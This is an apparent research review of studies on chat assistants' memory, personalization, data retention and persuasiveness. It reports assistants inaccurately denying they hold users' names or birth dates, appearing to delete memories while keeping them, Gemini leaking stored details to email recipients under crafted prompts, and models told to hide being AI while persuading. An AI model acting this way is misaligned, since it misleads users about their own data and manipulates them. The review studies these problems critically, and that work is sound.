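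Simulated users can also be too uniform. When Wang, Ho and Koyejo gave the models random past conversations from a public collection, the recommendations varied less than they did for real users. Short invented biographies made them vary more. Researchers would therefore need to check simulated users against real accounts before relying on them, and the right method may differ between products. Meta AI can use a person's age and gender from Meta's other services, so a profile that states them may be more realistic there than for ChatGPT.

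Entezami and Endres (2026), in *Biased or Personalized?*, studied 20 people using ChatGPT for software tasks. They found that memory can matter for work as well as for recommendations, since personalization changed what the participants produced. Participants disagreed about whether this helped, and some who were planning software found it unhelpful because they already knew what they wanted.

### Credit cards and places to live

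The gender differences in Gemini's recommendations deserve attention because they concern money and housing. To see who might be worse off, Wang and colleagues looked up each recommended card's annual fee and each neighbourhood's median household income. Gemini tended to recommend cards with lower fees and neighbourhoods with lower incomes to women, but the differences were very small.

The evidence so far does not clearly show that this is harmful. A card with a lower fee may be the better choice, and the income figures were crude, using a single number for all of Los Angeles. The study also can't show that Gemini used gender, because women and men may have searched for different things or given it different information about their budgets. Researchers could test this by changing only the gender in otherwise identical profiles, although the *Black Panther* result suggests that this might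 exaggerate the effect.

American law already restricts this kind of tailoring in advertising. The Fair Housing Act prohibits housing advertisements that target people by race or gender, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in advertising financial services. After legal challenges, Facebook and other platforms tightened their rules for such advertisements. Wang and colleagues think it is unclear how these laws apply to a chatbot's advice when nobody has paid for the recommendation. The laws would also be hard to enforce, because a woman who gets five suggestions cannot know what a man with similar finances would have got.

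Removing all personalization would also have drawbacks. In a separate survey of 1,200 people, Black respondents were more likely than White ones to want answers tailored to their race, and women were more likely than men to want answers tailored to their gender. Both groups also worried more about stereotyped answers. On a scale from 0 to 10, Black respondents rated this worry at 6.4 and White respondents at 3.6. Wang and colleagues call this a double bind, because users who turn personalization on risk being stereotyped, but if they turn it off, they may get answers meant for a typical user who is not much like them.

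The researchers also concluded that the assistants usually personalized more than people wanted, except when recommending cuisines and dating apps. This conclusion is less convincing because they compared the percentage of people who wanted personalization with the percentage of recommendations outside the top five. These percentages measure different things, and noise raises only the second.

### Political memories and news sources

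The field study included no questions about politics. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) stored typically Republican or typically Democratic views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes in ChatGPT accounts, as memories or custom instructions, without naming a party. They then asked eight questions on other subjects.

ChatGPT's opinions matched the political views stored in each account. When asked how to improve America, it suggested securing the border to the user with Republican custom instructions and investing in clean energy to the user with Democratic ones. Its answers about the effects of climate change were much the same for everyone, and its choice of news stories had no visible connection with the user's politics. However, the researchers asked most questions only once per account. When they asked for news again on another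 day, the same account got mostly different stories, so a modest political slant would have been very hard to see.

In April 2026, Columbia Journalism Review pointed out that nobody had directly tested the effect of personalization on news sources. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) has since described a much better controlled test than earlier studies. Hagar gave six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 midterm elections, such as which party would win the Senate. Each question came with ten fixed search results: three from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones, three from right-leaning ones, and one article that promoted a false claim or a conspiracy theory.

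In most trials, the model also received a short memory about the user. Each of these had a matching trial with the same model, question and order of results but no memory. Hagar repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 trials. As a further check, Hagar included a memory that mentioned only that the user kept a houseplant on their desk, and it had no detectable effect.

Memories that said the user liked a particular publisher had the largest effect, making that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. When the favourite publisher was right-leaning, for example, the share of GPT-6 Astra's answers that cited it rose from 24 to 78 percent. Claude models already cited most of the ten results, so in their answers the memory mainly moved the favourite nearer the top.

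Hagar measured political slant from the first three sources in each answer. If R of them lean right, L lean left and n is the number of sources counted, then

balance = (R − L) / n

All six models leaned left in the sources they cited when they had no memory of the user. An answer scores −0.33 if two of its first three sources lean left and the other leans right. Identifying the user as a Republican moved the average score 0.125 to the right, equivalent to replacing a left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. Identifying the user as a Democrat moved it 0.035 to the left, which was not statistically significant. Two occupations each associated with one party, college professor and real estate broker, also had no significant effect, so the models did not seem to infer people's politics from their jobs.

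The most worrying memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. It shifted the sources to the right by about as much as the Republican memory did, and made the models 6.3 percentage points more likely, on average, to cite the misleading article. The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 cited the article in 54 percent of its answers with this memory and 24 percent without, while the OpenAI models never cited it. A citation can accompany a rebuttal, so these figures do not measure how many answers endorsed the false claim.

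Commercial assistants could show weaker effects than Hagar's system did. He placed a single sentence about the user directly before the question, where it was likely to affect the answer. A commercial assistant might have hundreds of memories and leave that one out. The effects could also be stronger, because memory can change the search query too, and Hagar kept the search results fixed.

### What can be compared with search

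Hagar concludes that assistants are closer to personalized social media than to search engines. The contrast is clearest for a favourite publisher. When Hannák and colleagues had accounts always click on the same news outlet for a month, Google ranked it no higher for them. In Hagar's test, a single sentence stating a preference made a publisher more prominent. But a stated preference is much stronger information than a record of clicks, and users who have said they like a newspaper may be glad to see it cited. Party identity had a far smaller effect, but the result still differs from the 2020 audit of Google, in which months of partisan browsing did not make the results match a user's politics.

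Location is the only influence that researchers have measured in roughly the same way for search engines and chat assistants. Changing the American city reduced the overlap between sources by 0.02 beyond noise for ordinary Google results in Grossman and colleagues' audit, and by 0.14 for ChatGPT's answers about nearby services in Chen and Koudas's audit. These numbers depend heavily on the questions the researchers chose, so they do not show that ChatGPT is seven times as sensitive to location as Google.

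Hannák and colleagues found that personalization changed about one Google result in ten after they subtracted noise. Nobody has made a comparable measurement of how memory changes chat assistants' answers using real accounts. The field study's variation scores include noise, which the offline comparison doesn't fully remove. The study also used small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, mostly before ChatGPT drew on past chats. Newer models with fuller memories might tailor their answers more, or they might be better at ignoring irrelevant facts.

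A comparable study would ask each question twice with memory off and once with it on, in the same account and at the same time. If J is the Jaccard index, the effect of memory would be

J(off, off again) − J(off, on)

Researchers could do the same for search, with the user's history turned on and off. This would work for lists of sources, products or employers, but it works badly for advice. In Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's study, the accounts with opposing politics got answers about climate change with much the same content, yet the Jaccard index for the words in those answers was only 0.31 to 0.35. For the pharmacist's question, researchers would have to classify what each answer recommends and check whether memory changes the recommendation.

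### The user's own wording

Two people can get different answers without any personalization because they ask different questions. Leung and Urminsky studied this in 21 experiments with 9,906 people, reported in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (2025). They asked people for their views on subjects such as caffeine and nuclear energy, then asked what they would type into Google to learn more. People who thought caffeine was healthy were somewhat more likely to search for its benefits. The correlation between people's views and their searches was weak, ranging from 0.13 to 0.34 across seven topics, and few people said they were trying to confirm what they already believed.

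To test whether the wording of a query affects what people believe afterward, the researchers randomly assigned participants to search Google for either "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Because the assignment was random, any later difference in opinion had to come from the search. In another experiment, participants read an answer that ChatGPT had given to one of the same phrases. The table shows the difference in opinion between the two groups, in standard deviations.

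| Topic | After Google results | After a ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |

The wording made a difference in both systems, even though ChatGPT's answers also mentioned the opposing view. We can't tell from the table which system is more sensitive to wording, because the experiments used different participants and the older GPT-3.5 model. The search results also affected behaviour. In a laboratory experiment with 346 students, 52 percent of those told to search Google for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36 percent of those told to search for its risks.

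The user's wording could matter more in chat than in search, because people can write several sentences to an assistant where they would type a few words into a search engine. If the pharmacist asks "how do I get out of this job before it ruins my health?", the assistant has a one-sided account of the problem even with memory off, and with memory on it may also have several months of similar complaints.

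Leung and Urminsky found that asking people to think about how a different search might have turned out reduced the effect but did not remove it. Changing the answers worked better. In one experiment, 793 people wrote their own questions about how age affects mental abilities. Half used a chatbot instructed to give the most relevant answer, and the others used one instructed to cover several perspectives, which did not need to know anything about its users. Those who got the broader answers ended up with a more positive view of ageing than the other group and rated their answers just as useful and relevant.

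## What chat assistants store and infer about their users

Memory can change an answer only if the assistant has stored something relevant. Researchers can check what ChatGPT stores more easily than how it uses that information, because users can download their data and share it.

### What ChatGPT saved about real users

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. In a data donation, they request that copy and give it to researchers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) used donations from 80 regular ChatGPT users recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. Each download included the person's conversations and every memory ChatGPT had saved, so the researchers could trace a memory back to the message that triggered it. ChatGPT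 had saved no memories for 15 of the users and 2,050 for the other 65, an average of about 32 each.

Of these memories, 84, or 4 percent, followed a message that asked ChatGPT to remember, save or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96 percent without being asked. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store". The words they list are all English, and 30 of the 65 people mainly used other languages, so the search may have missed some requests.

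Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label the memories, and it classified 28 percent as containing personal data under the GDPR, such as names or financial details. This is a narrow reading of the law, which covers any information relating to an identifiable person and so could include almost any note in a named account. The labels were also rough, since human annotators agreed with GPT-4o only 74 percent of the time.

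Seven percent of the memories contained data that the GDPR protects more strictly, most often about health. Participants had many memories each, so more than half of them (54 percent) had at least one such memory, and 35 percent had one about their health. OpenAI's policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not remember sensitive information unless the user asked it to. In its current help article, OpenAI only warns that such information can appear in memory.

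The researchers also found psychological information in 52 percent of the memories. They counted anything that described a mental state, including what someone knew, so most of this information was less intimate than the word "psychological" suggests. One memory recorded that a user had learned what a Gantt chart was. Nearly three-quarters of the psychological memories recorded a desire, which could be an ordinary preference or goal. Emotions appeared in about 7 percent of all memories. One memory said that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family, and another described a fear of failure in major career decisions. Memories like these could easily affect the answer to the pharmacist's question.

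Dash and colleagues conclude that 84 percent of the memories were grounded in what users had said. However, the 84 percent is an average of how many of a memory's words also appear in the user's history:

overlap = words in the memory that appear in the history / all words in the memory

Suppose the pharmacist has written "I hate night shifts" in one chat and "my sister loves gardening" in another. The false memory "loves night shifts" would score 1, or 100 percent, because all three words appear somewhere in the history. An accurate paraphrase could score much lower if it used words that don't appear there.

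In their other, more informative test, the researchers had GPT-4o judge whether each memory followed from the conversations. It rated 77 percent as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logical inferences, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. Some memories got low ratings for reasons other than a bad inference, such as relying on an uploaded file that GPT-4o couldn't see. Others went slightly beyond what the user said. For example, when a user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana, which is probably true. By these ratings, up to 23 percent of memories went beyond what users had told ChatGPT.

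### A larger collection, and who is missing

Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, examined 12,112 memories from 766 people, including users in India, Brazil and Pakistan. GPT-5 labelled the memories, and Garimella calls the results a first pass that still needs checking. About 65 percent were mundane, such as a preference for short replies or the fact that someone was learning Mandarin. Only 0.6 percent showed any sign that the user had asked for them.

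GPT-5 classed 84 memories, from 46 people, as highly sensitive. These were less than 1 percent of the memories, but they came from 6 percent of the people. One memory listed six drugs that a user was taking, most of them with doses. Another contained the username and password from a student's database homework.

More than a quarter of the users had memories that identified somebody else, such as a child's name and age or the behaviour of an ex-partner. The people described have no way to see or delete these notes. A combination of memories can also identify the user. For example, a senior data engineer at a named company who lives in Berlin and has a pregnant wife called Maria would be easy to find, although many people live in Berlin and many have a pregnant wife called Maria. Of the 577 users with at least three memories, GPT-5 put 13 at high risk of being identified this way and most of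 the others at medium risk.

Both collections leave out people who wouldn't share their conversations, and those people may have the most sensitive saved memories. Wang and colleagues also asked participants in their 2025 field study to share their saved memories, and expected them to withhold the more sensitive ones. The memories they received still included detailed health histories and accounts of illicit drug use. One recorded a plan to investigate Claude as an alternative to ChatGPT.

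Dash's sample differs from the general public in other ways. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use to qualify. Nearly three-quarters were men, and only two were 65 or older. Heavy users probably accumulate more memories than occasional ones, so the sample could exaggerate how much ChatGPT stores about a typical user, even if it understates how sensitive the memories are.

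Both audits also covered only the individual notes that ChatGPT saved during conversations, not the broader summaries of past chats that it began to use in 2025, which may contain more inference. Wang and colleagues quote from one such summary published online. It classed 25 percent of a user's messages as good interactions and 7 percent as bad, and gave a location with a warning that it might be wrong if the user had a VPN.

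### What assistants recalled about invented people

Donated data can't show whether an assistant has more information about a user than its memory page displays. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested this in June and July 2026 with free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. They invented two people with 83 personal details each, from blood type to gambling problems, and chose unusual values that a model would be unlikely to guess. Each simulated user mentioned the details while asking for ordinary help, such as drafting an email, and never asked the assistant to remember anything.

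The researchers then deleted the chats but kept the saved memories. They checked the memory page, asked "What do you remember about me?", and finally asked about each detail separately. The table shows the share of the 83 details they found with each method.

| Assistant | On the memory page | After the general question | After a question about each detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% |
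| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 30% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 35% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% |
| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% |

Asking about each detail revealed, on average, 21 percentage points more than the memory page did. The gap was 31 points for ChatGPT and zero for Claude. Jarin and colleagues attribute the gap to stored information that users can't see. Another possible explanation is that the assistants could still use the deleted chats, since deletion may take longer than the 48 hours the researchers waited.

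The percentages show how much an assistant can retain when someone reveals a lot in a few conversations, not how much it holds about a typical user, who would take much longer to mention 83 such details, if they ever did. The ranking of the assistants is also uncertain because it is based on only two invented people.

In a second version of the test, the simulated users pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this" and then asked for help with it. The share of details stored, by any of the three measures, rose from 40 to 65 percent for Copilot and from 31 to 47 percent for Claude. The pharmacist could therefore unintentionally add to an assistant's memory by pasting in a colleague's email. ChatGPT acknowledged saving 80 percent of the health details, while Claude acknowledged saving 3 percent, a figure that fits Anthropic's policy of leaving health out of Claude's memory by default.

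Chat assistants can also disclose stored details to other people. Jarin and colleagues gave Gemini access to email and used prompts designed to make it reveal these details. In 32 percent of these tests, Gemini sent the email recipient a personal detail that nobody had mentioned in the current chat.

### How a memory compares with a search history

If the pharmacist searches for "sertraline side effects", the search might concern the pharmacist's own treatment, a patient's or a relative's, and a search engine would have to guess which from other searches and clicks. An assistant might have stored that the user takes sertraline and sleeps badly after night shifts. Dash and colleagues describe the same contrast between ChatGPT and platforms such as Google and TikTok, which infer broad interests from behaviour because advertisers need little more than that. ChatGPT mostly stored lasting goals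 and preferences, which users had usually stated themselves.

| | Search history | Assistant's memory |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains | Queries and clicks, often over many years | Short notes or a summary drawn from conversations |
| What it states openly | What someone looked up, and when | Preferences, plans, jobs, relationships, sometimes diagnoses |
| What someone must infer | Why they looked it up, and for whom | Whether the note is accurate, still true and relevant |

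A search history may still reveal things that a memory file doesn't. People look up symptoms or debts that they would not discuss with anyone, including a chatbot, and the pharmacist's 15 years of searches cover far more of life than a few months of chats. But a memory file is easier to read. Garimella points out that someone who wanted a quick picture of a person would choose it over the full chat history, because it contains only what seemed worth keeping. For the same reason, it is easier to use than a long list of searches.

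None of these audits compared the two records for the same people. For a fair comparison, researchers could ask volunteers to donate both, then test how accurately someone could answer the same questions about each volunteer from one record or the other. The view that assistants hold more intimate data is plausible, and the examples support it, but nobody has measured the difference.

It is also unclear whether more intimate data leads to more personalized answers. Dash and colleagues built a tool that removes personal details from questions, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They tried it on 36 questions that had caused ChatGPT to save a memory. ChatGPT's answers to the rewritten questions resembled its original answers about as closely as its answers to the original questions without their context did. Annotators judged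 around nine in ten of the rewritten questions to be as useful as the originals. For many questions, then, the personal information seems to add little. But the test was small, and an overall similarity score could miss a single added sentence, such as advice that the pharmacist resign.

The studies of assistants' answers don't settle the question either. Wang's field study found few differences by race or gender, and the largest effect in Hagar's test came from a favourite publisher, which isn't very sensitive information. Garimella proposes testing whether a remembered illness changes how an assistant describes risks, or whether a remembered religion changes its tone. For now, the effect of the most sensitive memories on ordinary advice is largely presumed. Those memories could still do harm without affecting any answer, for instance if someone else got into the account.

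### Whether users know what an assistant remembers

In the 2025 field study, 68 percent of ChatGPT users did not know that it kept saved memories, including 55 percent of those who had some. After looking at their saved memories, 23 percent wanted to edit them for privacy reasons, 36 percent thought they might, and 42 percent wanted no changes.

At that point 91 percent said they would use memory in future. By the end of the study, after they had seen how their assistants personalized answers to its questions, only 26 percent wanted to keep personalization on. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers had told everyone to turn personalization on for it, so some participants may just have wanted their old settings back. But about a quarter of those who wanted it off asked for instructions, which took extra time for no extra pay, so they clearly meant it. In Wang's separate survey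 of 1,200 people who had not taken part in the study, more than half said they would enable each of four kinds of personalization.

Users can ask an assistant what it knows about them, but the answer may be wrong. Wang and colleagues tested this with names, which are easy to check.

| Situation | Assistant said it knew the name | Assistant said it did not |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, name in the user's custom instructions | 154 people, 9 of whom got a wrong name | 97 people |
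| ChatGPT, no name in the custom instructions | 36 people, 15 of whom got a wrong name | 113 people |
| Gemini, which probably had access to the name | 67 people, 19 of whom got a wrong name | 333 people |

Some names in the second row may have come from earlier chats, so a correct name there isn't necessarily a mistake. But 97 people had typed their name into the settings, and ChatGPT still replied that it did not have it. A year later, Jarin and colleagues saw Copilot similarly deny having a user's birth date when asked directly, then reveal it in response to a different prompt. A denial is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

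### Deleting what an assistant knows

Bogen reported in July 2025 that her team got inconsistent results when it asked several assistants to delete memories. Sometimes an assistant deleted the memory. At other times its replies suggested that the memory was gone, and only further questioning showed that it still had the information and was withholding it. Bogen also noted that xAI had instructed its assistant, Grok, never to confirm that it had forgotten something.

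Her essay includes no transcripts, and a reader commented that they tried to reproduce the result with ChatGPT and couldn't. The explanation that the assistant was holding information back is unreliable because it came from the assistant itself. Bogen explains that users may have to delete both a memory and the chat it came from, so the fact might have remained in an old conversation.

*FORGETMENOT* offers more systematic evidence. Jarin and colleagues deleted both the chats and the saved memories, waited 48 hours, and asked about each detail again. For details that the simulated users had mentioned in passing, ChatGPT revealed the right answer in 27 percent of its replies, compared with 35 percent when only the chats had been deleted. For Claude and Gemini, the share fell from about 10 percent to less than 1 percent. ChatGPT still revealed a simulated user's drug use and history of harassment.

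Copilot's results are harder to explain. Full deletion barely changed the share for details mentioned in passing, from 25 to 24 percent, but cut it from 33 to 2 percent for details in pasted text. The study had no control account that had never received the details, which would have shown how often an assistant guesses correctly. A test after two days also doesn't show that any result is permanent. OpenAI warns that deletion can take time, and when a user turns off the use of past chats, it schedules the information drawn from them for deletion within 30 days.

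OpenAI says publicly that users control ChatGPT's memories of them. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), Samir Ahmed, who led OpenAI's personalization team, said that users could delete a memory in the settings, delete the associated chat, or tell ChatGPT what to forget. But according to OpenAI's current help article, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete the memory, the original chat and any other source that mentions it, such as a file or a connected email account. Turning memory off leaves the chats in place, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns it on again.

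Notebookcheck reported in July 2026 that deleting a chat in Claude or Gemini also removes the memories that came from it. But in Jarin's audit, both assistants still recalled at least a quarter of the details two days after the researchers deleted the chats.

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's controls since the 2025 tests. The memory system it launched in June 2026 replaces the list of saved memories with a summary that users can read and correct, and some answers now show their sources. But OpenAI says the summary may omit details, and the "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT bring up a fact less often without deleting the source.

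Some users preferred the older list because they could see and edit each item. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, one of them asked for a way to pin exact memories so that ChatGPT could not rewrite or merge them. OpenAI still lets some users switch back to the list, but neither the list nor the summary shows everything ChatGPT might draw on from past chats.

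## Whether knowing the person makes an assistant more persuasive

Experiments on persuasion test the effect of personal data more directly than studies of ordinary advice do. Researchers ask people for their opinion on an issue, have a language model argue with them, with or without information about them, and then ask again. The largest experiment found that personal data makes very little difference to how persuasive a model is. The best-known one seemed to show a much larger effect, but its best-known figure compares a model with a human, so the two results conflict less than they appear to.

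### The 81 percent figure

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans take part in short online debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers assigned each participant a side and asked them before and after the debate how much they agreed with the proposition, on a scale from 1 to 5.

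The odds of agreeing more with the opponent after the debate were 81.2 percent higher for people who debated GPT-4 when it had access to their personal data than for people who debated a human who did not. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

This does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81.2 percent more people. Suppose 30 in 100 people agree with their opponent after debating a human. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.812 gives 0.78, and the matching probability is

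0.78 / (1 + 0.78) ≈ 0.44

So 44 in 100 people would agree after debating GPT-4 when it has their personal data. The table applies the estimates for all four kinds of opponent to the same hypothetical starting point.

| Opponent | Odds relative to a human without data | People who agree, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 30 |
| Human with personal data | 0.843 | 27 |
| GPT-4 | 1.219 | 34 |
| GPT-4 with personal data | 1.812 | 44 |

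The effect of personal data on GPT-4 is the difference between the last two rows. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.487, so the data raised GPT-4's odds by an estimated 48.7 percent. The original article called this difference statistically significant, but in September Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error. The corrected P value is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 2.9 percent decrease in the odds to a 127.6 percent increase. In the example, GPT-4 might persuade from 34 to 54 people with personal data, compared with 34 without it. According to the correction, the study cannot conclusively establish an advantage from personalization.

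The study had only 150 debates in each of the two GPT-4 conditions, too few to settle whether personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive. The researchers also told the personalized version to use the information "astutely" to persuade its opponent, so the data was not the only difference between the conditions. They found no meaningful difference in writing style between the two versions. They suspected that GPT-4 had raised different points with different people, but did not test this.

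Other researchers have misread the 81.2 percent figure. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), dated a month after the correction, cites it as the advantage over a persuader without personal data, and describes a consensus that personalization is decisive. Every persuasive model in its experiment received the participant's profile, so the experiment could not test whether the profile helped.

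### Nearly 77,000 conversations

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) measured the same difference far more precisely. In three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models tried to persuade people on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants then rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

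The researchers personalized the models in three ways. The simplest was to add the participant's initial rating, and a written explanation of it, to the model's instructions. The second was to train models further on past conversations, along with each person's opinion, explanation and nine other facts about them, such as their age and party. The third was to add a reward model, a separate program that used all this information to score possible replies by how persuasive they were likely to be to a particular person, and to choose which one to send.

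Across all three methods combined, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to a conversation's persuasive effect (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Without personal data, a conversation moved people by 8.5 points. Someone who would otherwise have given a rating of 50 would therefore give 58.5 after talking to a model without personal data, and about 58.9 after talking to a model with it. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

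The table compares this with other changes the researchers tested.

| Change | Added persuasion (pp) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to supply information, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Having a reward model choose the replies of two open models | 2.32 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message, with GPT-4o | 2.94 |
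| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message, with GPT-4.5 | 3.60 |

The models were about 50 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a written message. The written messages moved people by 6.1 points with GPT-4o and 6.9 with GPT-4.5. The gap between conversation and written messages is some of the best evidence that chat itself adds to the risk. When the researchers contacted participants from one experiment a month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

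Part of the advantage of conversation may come from what people reveal about themselves while talking, which would also reduce the measured benefit of a profile. But people reveal things in ordinary use too, so the 0.43 points may still be a fair estimate of what this kind of profile adds to a conversation.

Models were most persuasive when they gave many facts and figures. In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each additional checkable claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. One or two extra claims were therefore associated with about as large an increase as all the personal data produced. The changes that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

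The two experiments are compatible. The corrected interval from Salvi and colleagues includes both zero and very large effects, so it also includes the small effect found in the *Science* paper. The *Science* study is larger and should count for much more because its estimate is much more precise, but that estimate is an average and could hide a large effect on a few people.

### Demographics or personality

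An earlier study by Hackenburg and Margetts, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested written political messages that GPT-4 tailored to people's demographic attributes. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to hide that it was an AI and to keep readers from noticing the targeting. They hoped to capture the strongest possible effect, but the tailored messages were no more persuasive than untailored ones.

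Two psychologists, Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, objected that this was the wrong kind of information. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), they argued that tailoring a message to someone's age or gender should not help if that trait matters little to the person, and that personality and moral values should work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their own result was not conclusive. They had tested one model and one way of prompting it, and thought later experiments might well find that tailoring helps.

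In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues had ChatGPT write advertisements, political appeals and health messages tailored to characteristics such as people's personality traits, political orientation or moral values. Across four studies, these messages influenced attitudes and intended behaviour. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the personalized messages also did better than non-personalized ones on outcomes such as how much people were willing to pay or donate.

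These results matter for memory because an assistant may store more than demographics. One memory in Dash and colleagues' collection described a fear of failure in major career decisions. An assistant with a similar note about the pharmacist could discourage a move by stressing the risk of regret, or encourage it by stressing the risk of being stuck. However, stating an intention is easier than acting on it, and the result for written messages may not carry over to conversations, where a model can ask people what worries them.

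*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports mixed results from an experiment with real money. Participants read a short social media post for each of six cancer charities, then could divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. Humans wrote half the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, while others addressed a group defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity, either the reader's own group or a very different one.

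In the first study, with 658 people, the matching posts raised no more money than the generic ones. In the second, with 642, the matching posts received an average of 13.7 percent of the bonus and the generic posts 11.1 percent, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Both studies used the same AI-written posts, but the second used new human writers, who wrote the personalized posts for people like themselves. The second study found no clear sign that personalization worked differently for human and AI posts, so it cannot show whether the new writers explain the change.

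Participants in both studies rated the AI's matching posts about as persuasive as its generic ones, and its mismatched posts as less persuasive. In the second study, matching posts scored 4.93 on a seven-point scale, generic posts 4.94 and mismatched posts 4.55. A wrong profile may weaken a message more than a correct one strengthens it. This could make memory less useful for persuasion, since some of what ChatGPT saves goes beyond what users told it. But the mismatched posts were wrong about most of a person's traits at once. For example, a post written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman was shown to an older, religious, right-leaning man. A single outdated memory would probably weaken a message less.

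### When the untailored assistant persuaded most

Yazan and colleagues found that even accurate tailoring can reduce persuasion. They told 407 people in the United Kingdom about a fictional city considering a flood barrier. A panel of experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

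Every version of the assistant used the same arguments. The assistant told some participants that it would explain the arguments with analogies and terms from their work, studies or hobbies, and then did so. The researchers also varied its tone, which was either warm, with praise and emojis, or neutral. They measured persuasion by how far participants' confidence in the experts fell on a scale from 0 to 100.

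The neutral assistant without tailoring was the most persuasive. Adding tailoring or warmth alone reduced the effect by about 7 points, while adding both left it close to the original level. People's decisions differed much less. In every version, 54 to 60 percent of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, and neither tailoring nor tone had a detectable effect. This may be the more important finding for the view that chat itself is the problem, because even a plain assistant turned more than half of these people against the experts.

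The tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and the extra words weren't about the budget, so they may have diluted the argument. The announcement may also have looked like an attempt to persuade. When the researchers controlled for length and readability, the separate effects of tailoring and warmth were no longer statistically significant. The tailoring was also much more superficial than memory allows. Explaining a flood barrier to the pharmacist in terms of drug doses is less personal than using the pharmacist's mortgage as a reason to stay in a job.

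### Heart rate and pupil size

A model can also adapt to information that people never meant to give it. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset while a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. In half the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size after each reply. The researchers did not reveal this during the first two of each person's four conversations.

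During that period, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at an average of 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, they moved towards its position 25 out of 47 times with the measurements (53 percent) and 12 out of 46 times without them (26 percent). The average shift in opinion was 0.57 points larger with the measurements on a seven-point scale, though the true difference could be from 0.06 to 1.07.

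These effects are much larger than those Hackenburg and colleagues found, but they may not come from the measurements alone. The chatbot that received the measurements also had instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone, while the other version had neither the measurements nor the instructions. The chatbot with the measurements also asked fewer questions, with question marks in 68 percent of its replies compared with 92 percent for the other version. A more assertive chatbot might have been more persuasive whatever it inferred about people's emotions. In a preliminary test, judges saw emotional adaptation in 15 percent of cases when the model had only the instructions and in nearly all cases when it also had the measurements. This suggests that the measurements affected the replies, but not that the model interpreted them correctly.

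The experiment had only 24 participants, recruited through university channels, so it is best taken as a reason to run a larger one. People rated the chatbot as less persuasive after learning about the sensors, but the researchers always disclosed them halfway through, so tiredness or practice could also have contributed.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from experiments without a suitable comparison. In a study by Costello and colleagues, conversations with a model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent. Yazan and colleagues point out that every persuasive conversation in it was personalized, so the study cannot show how much of the effect came from personalization.

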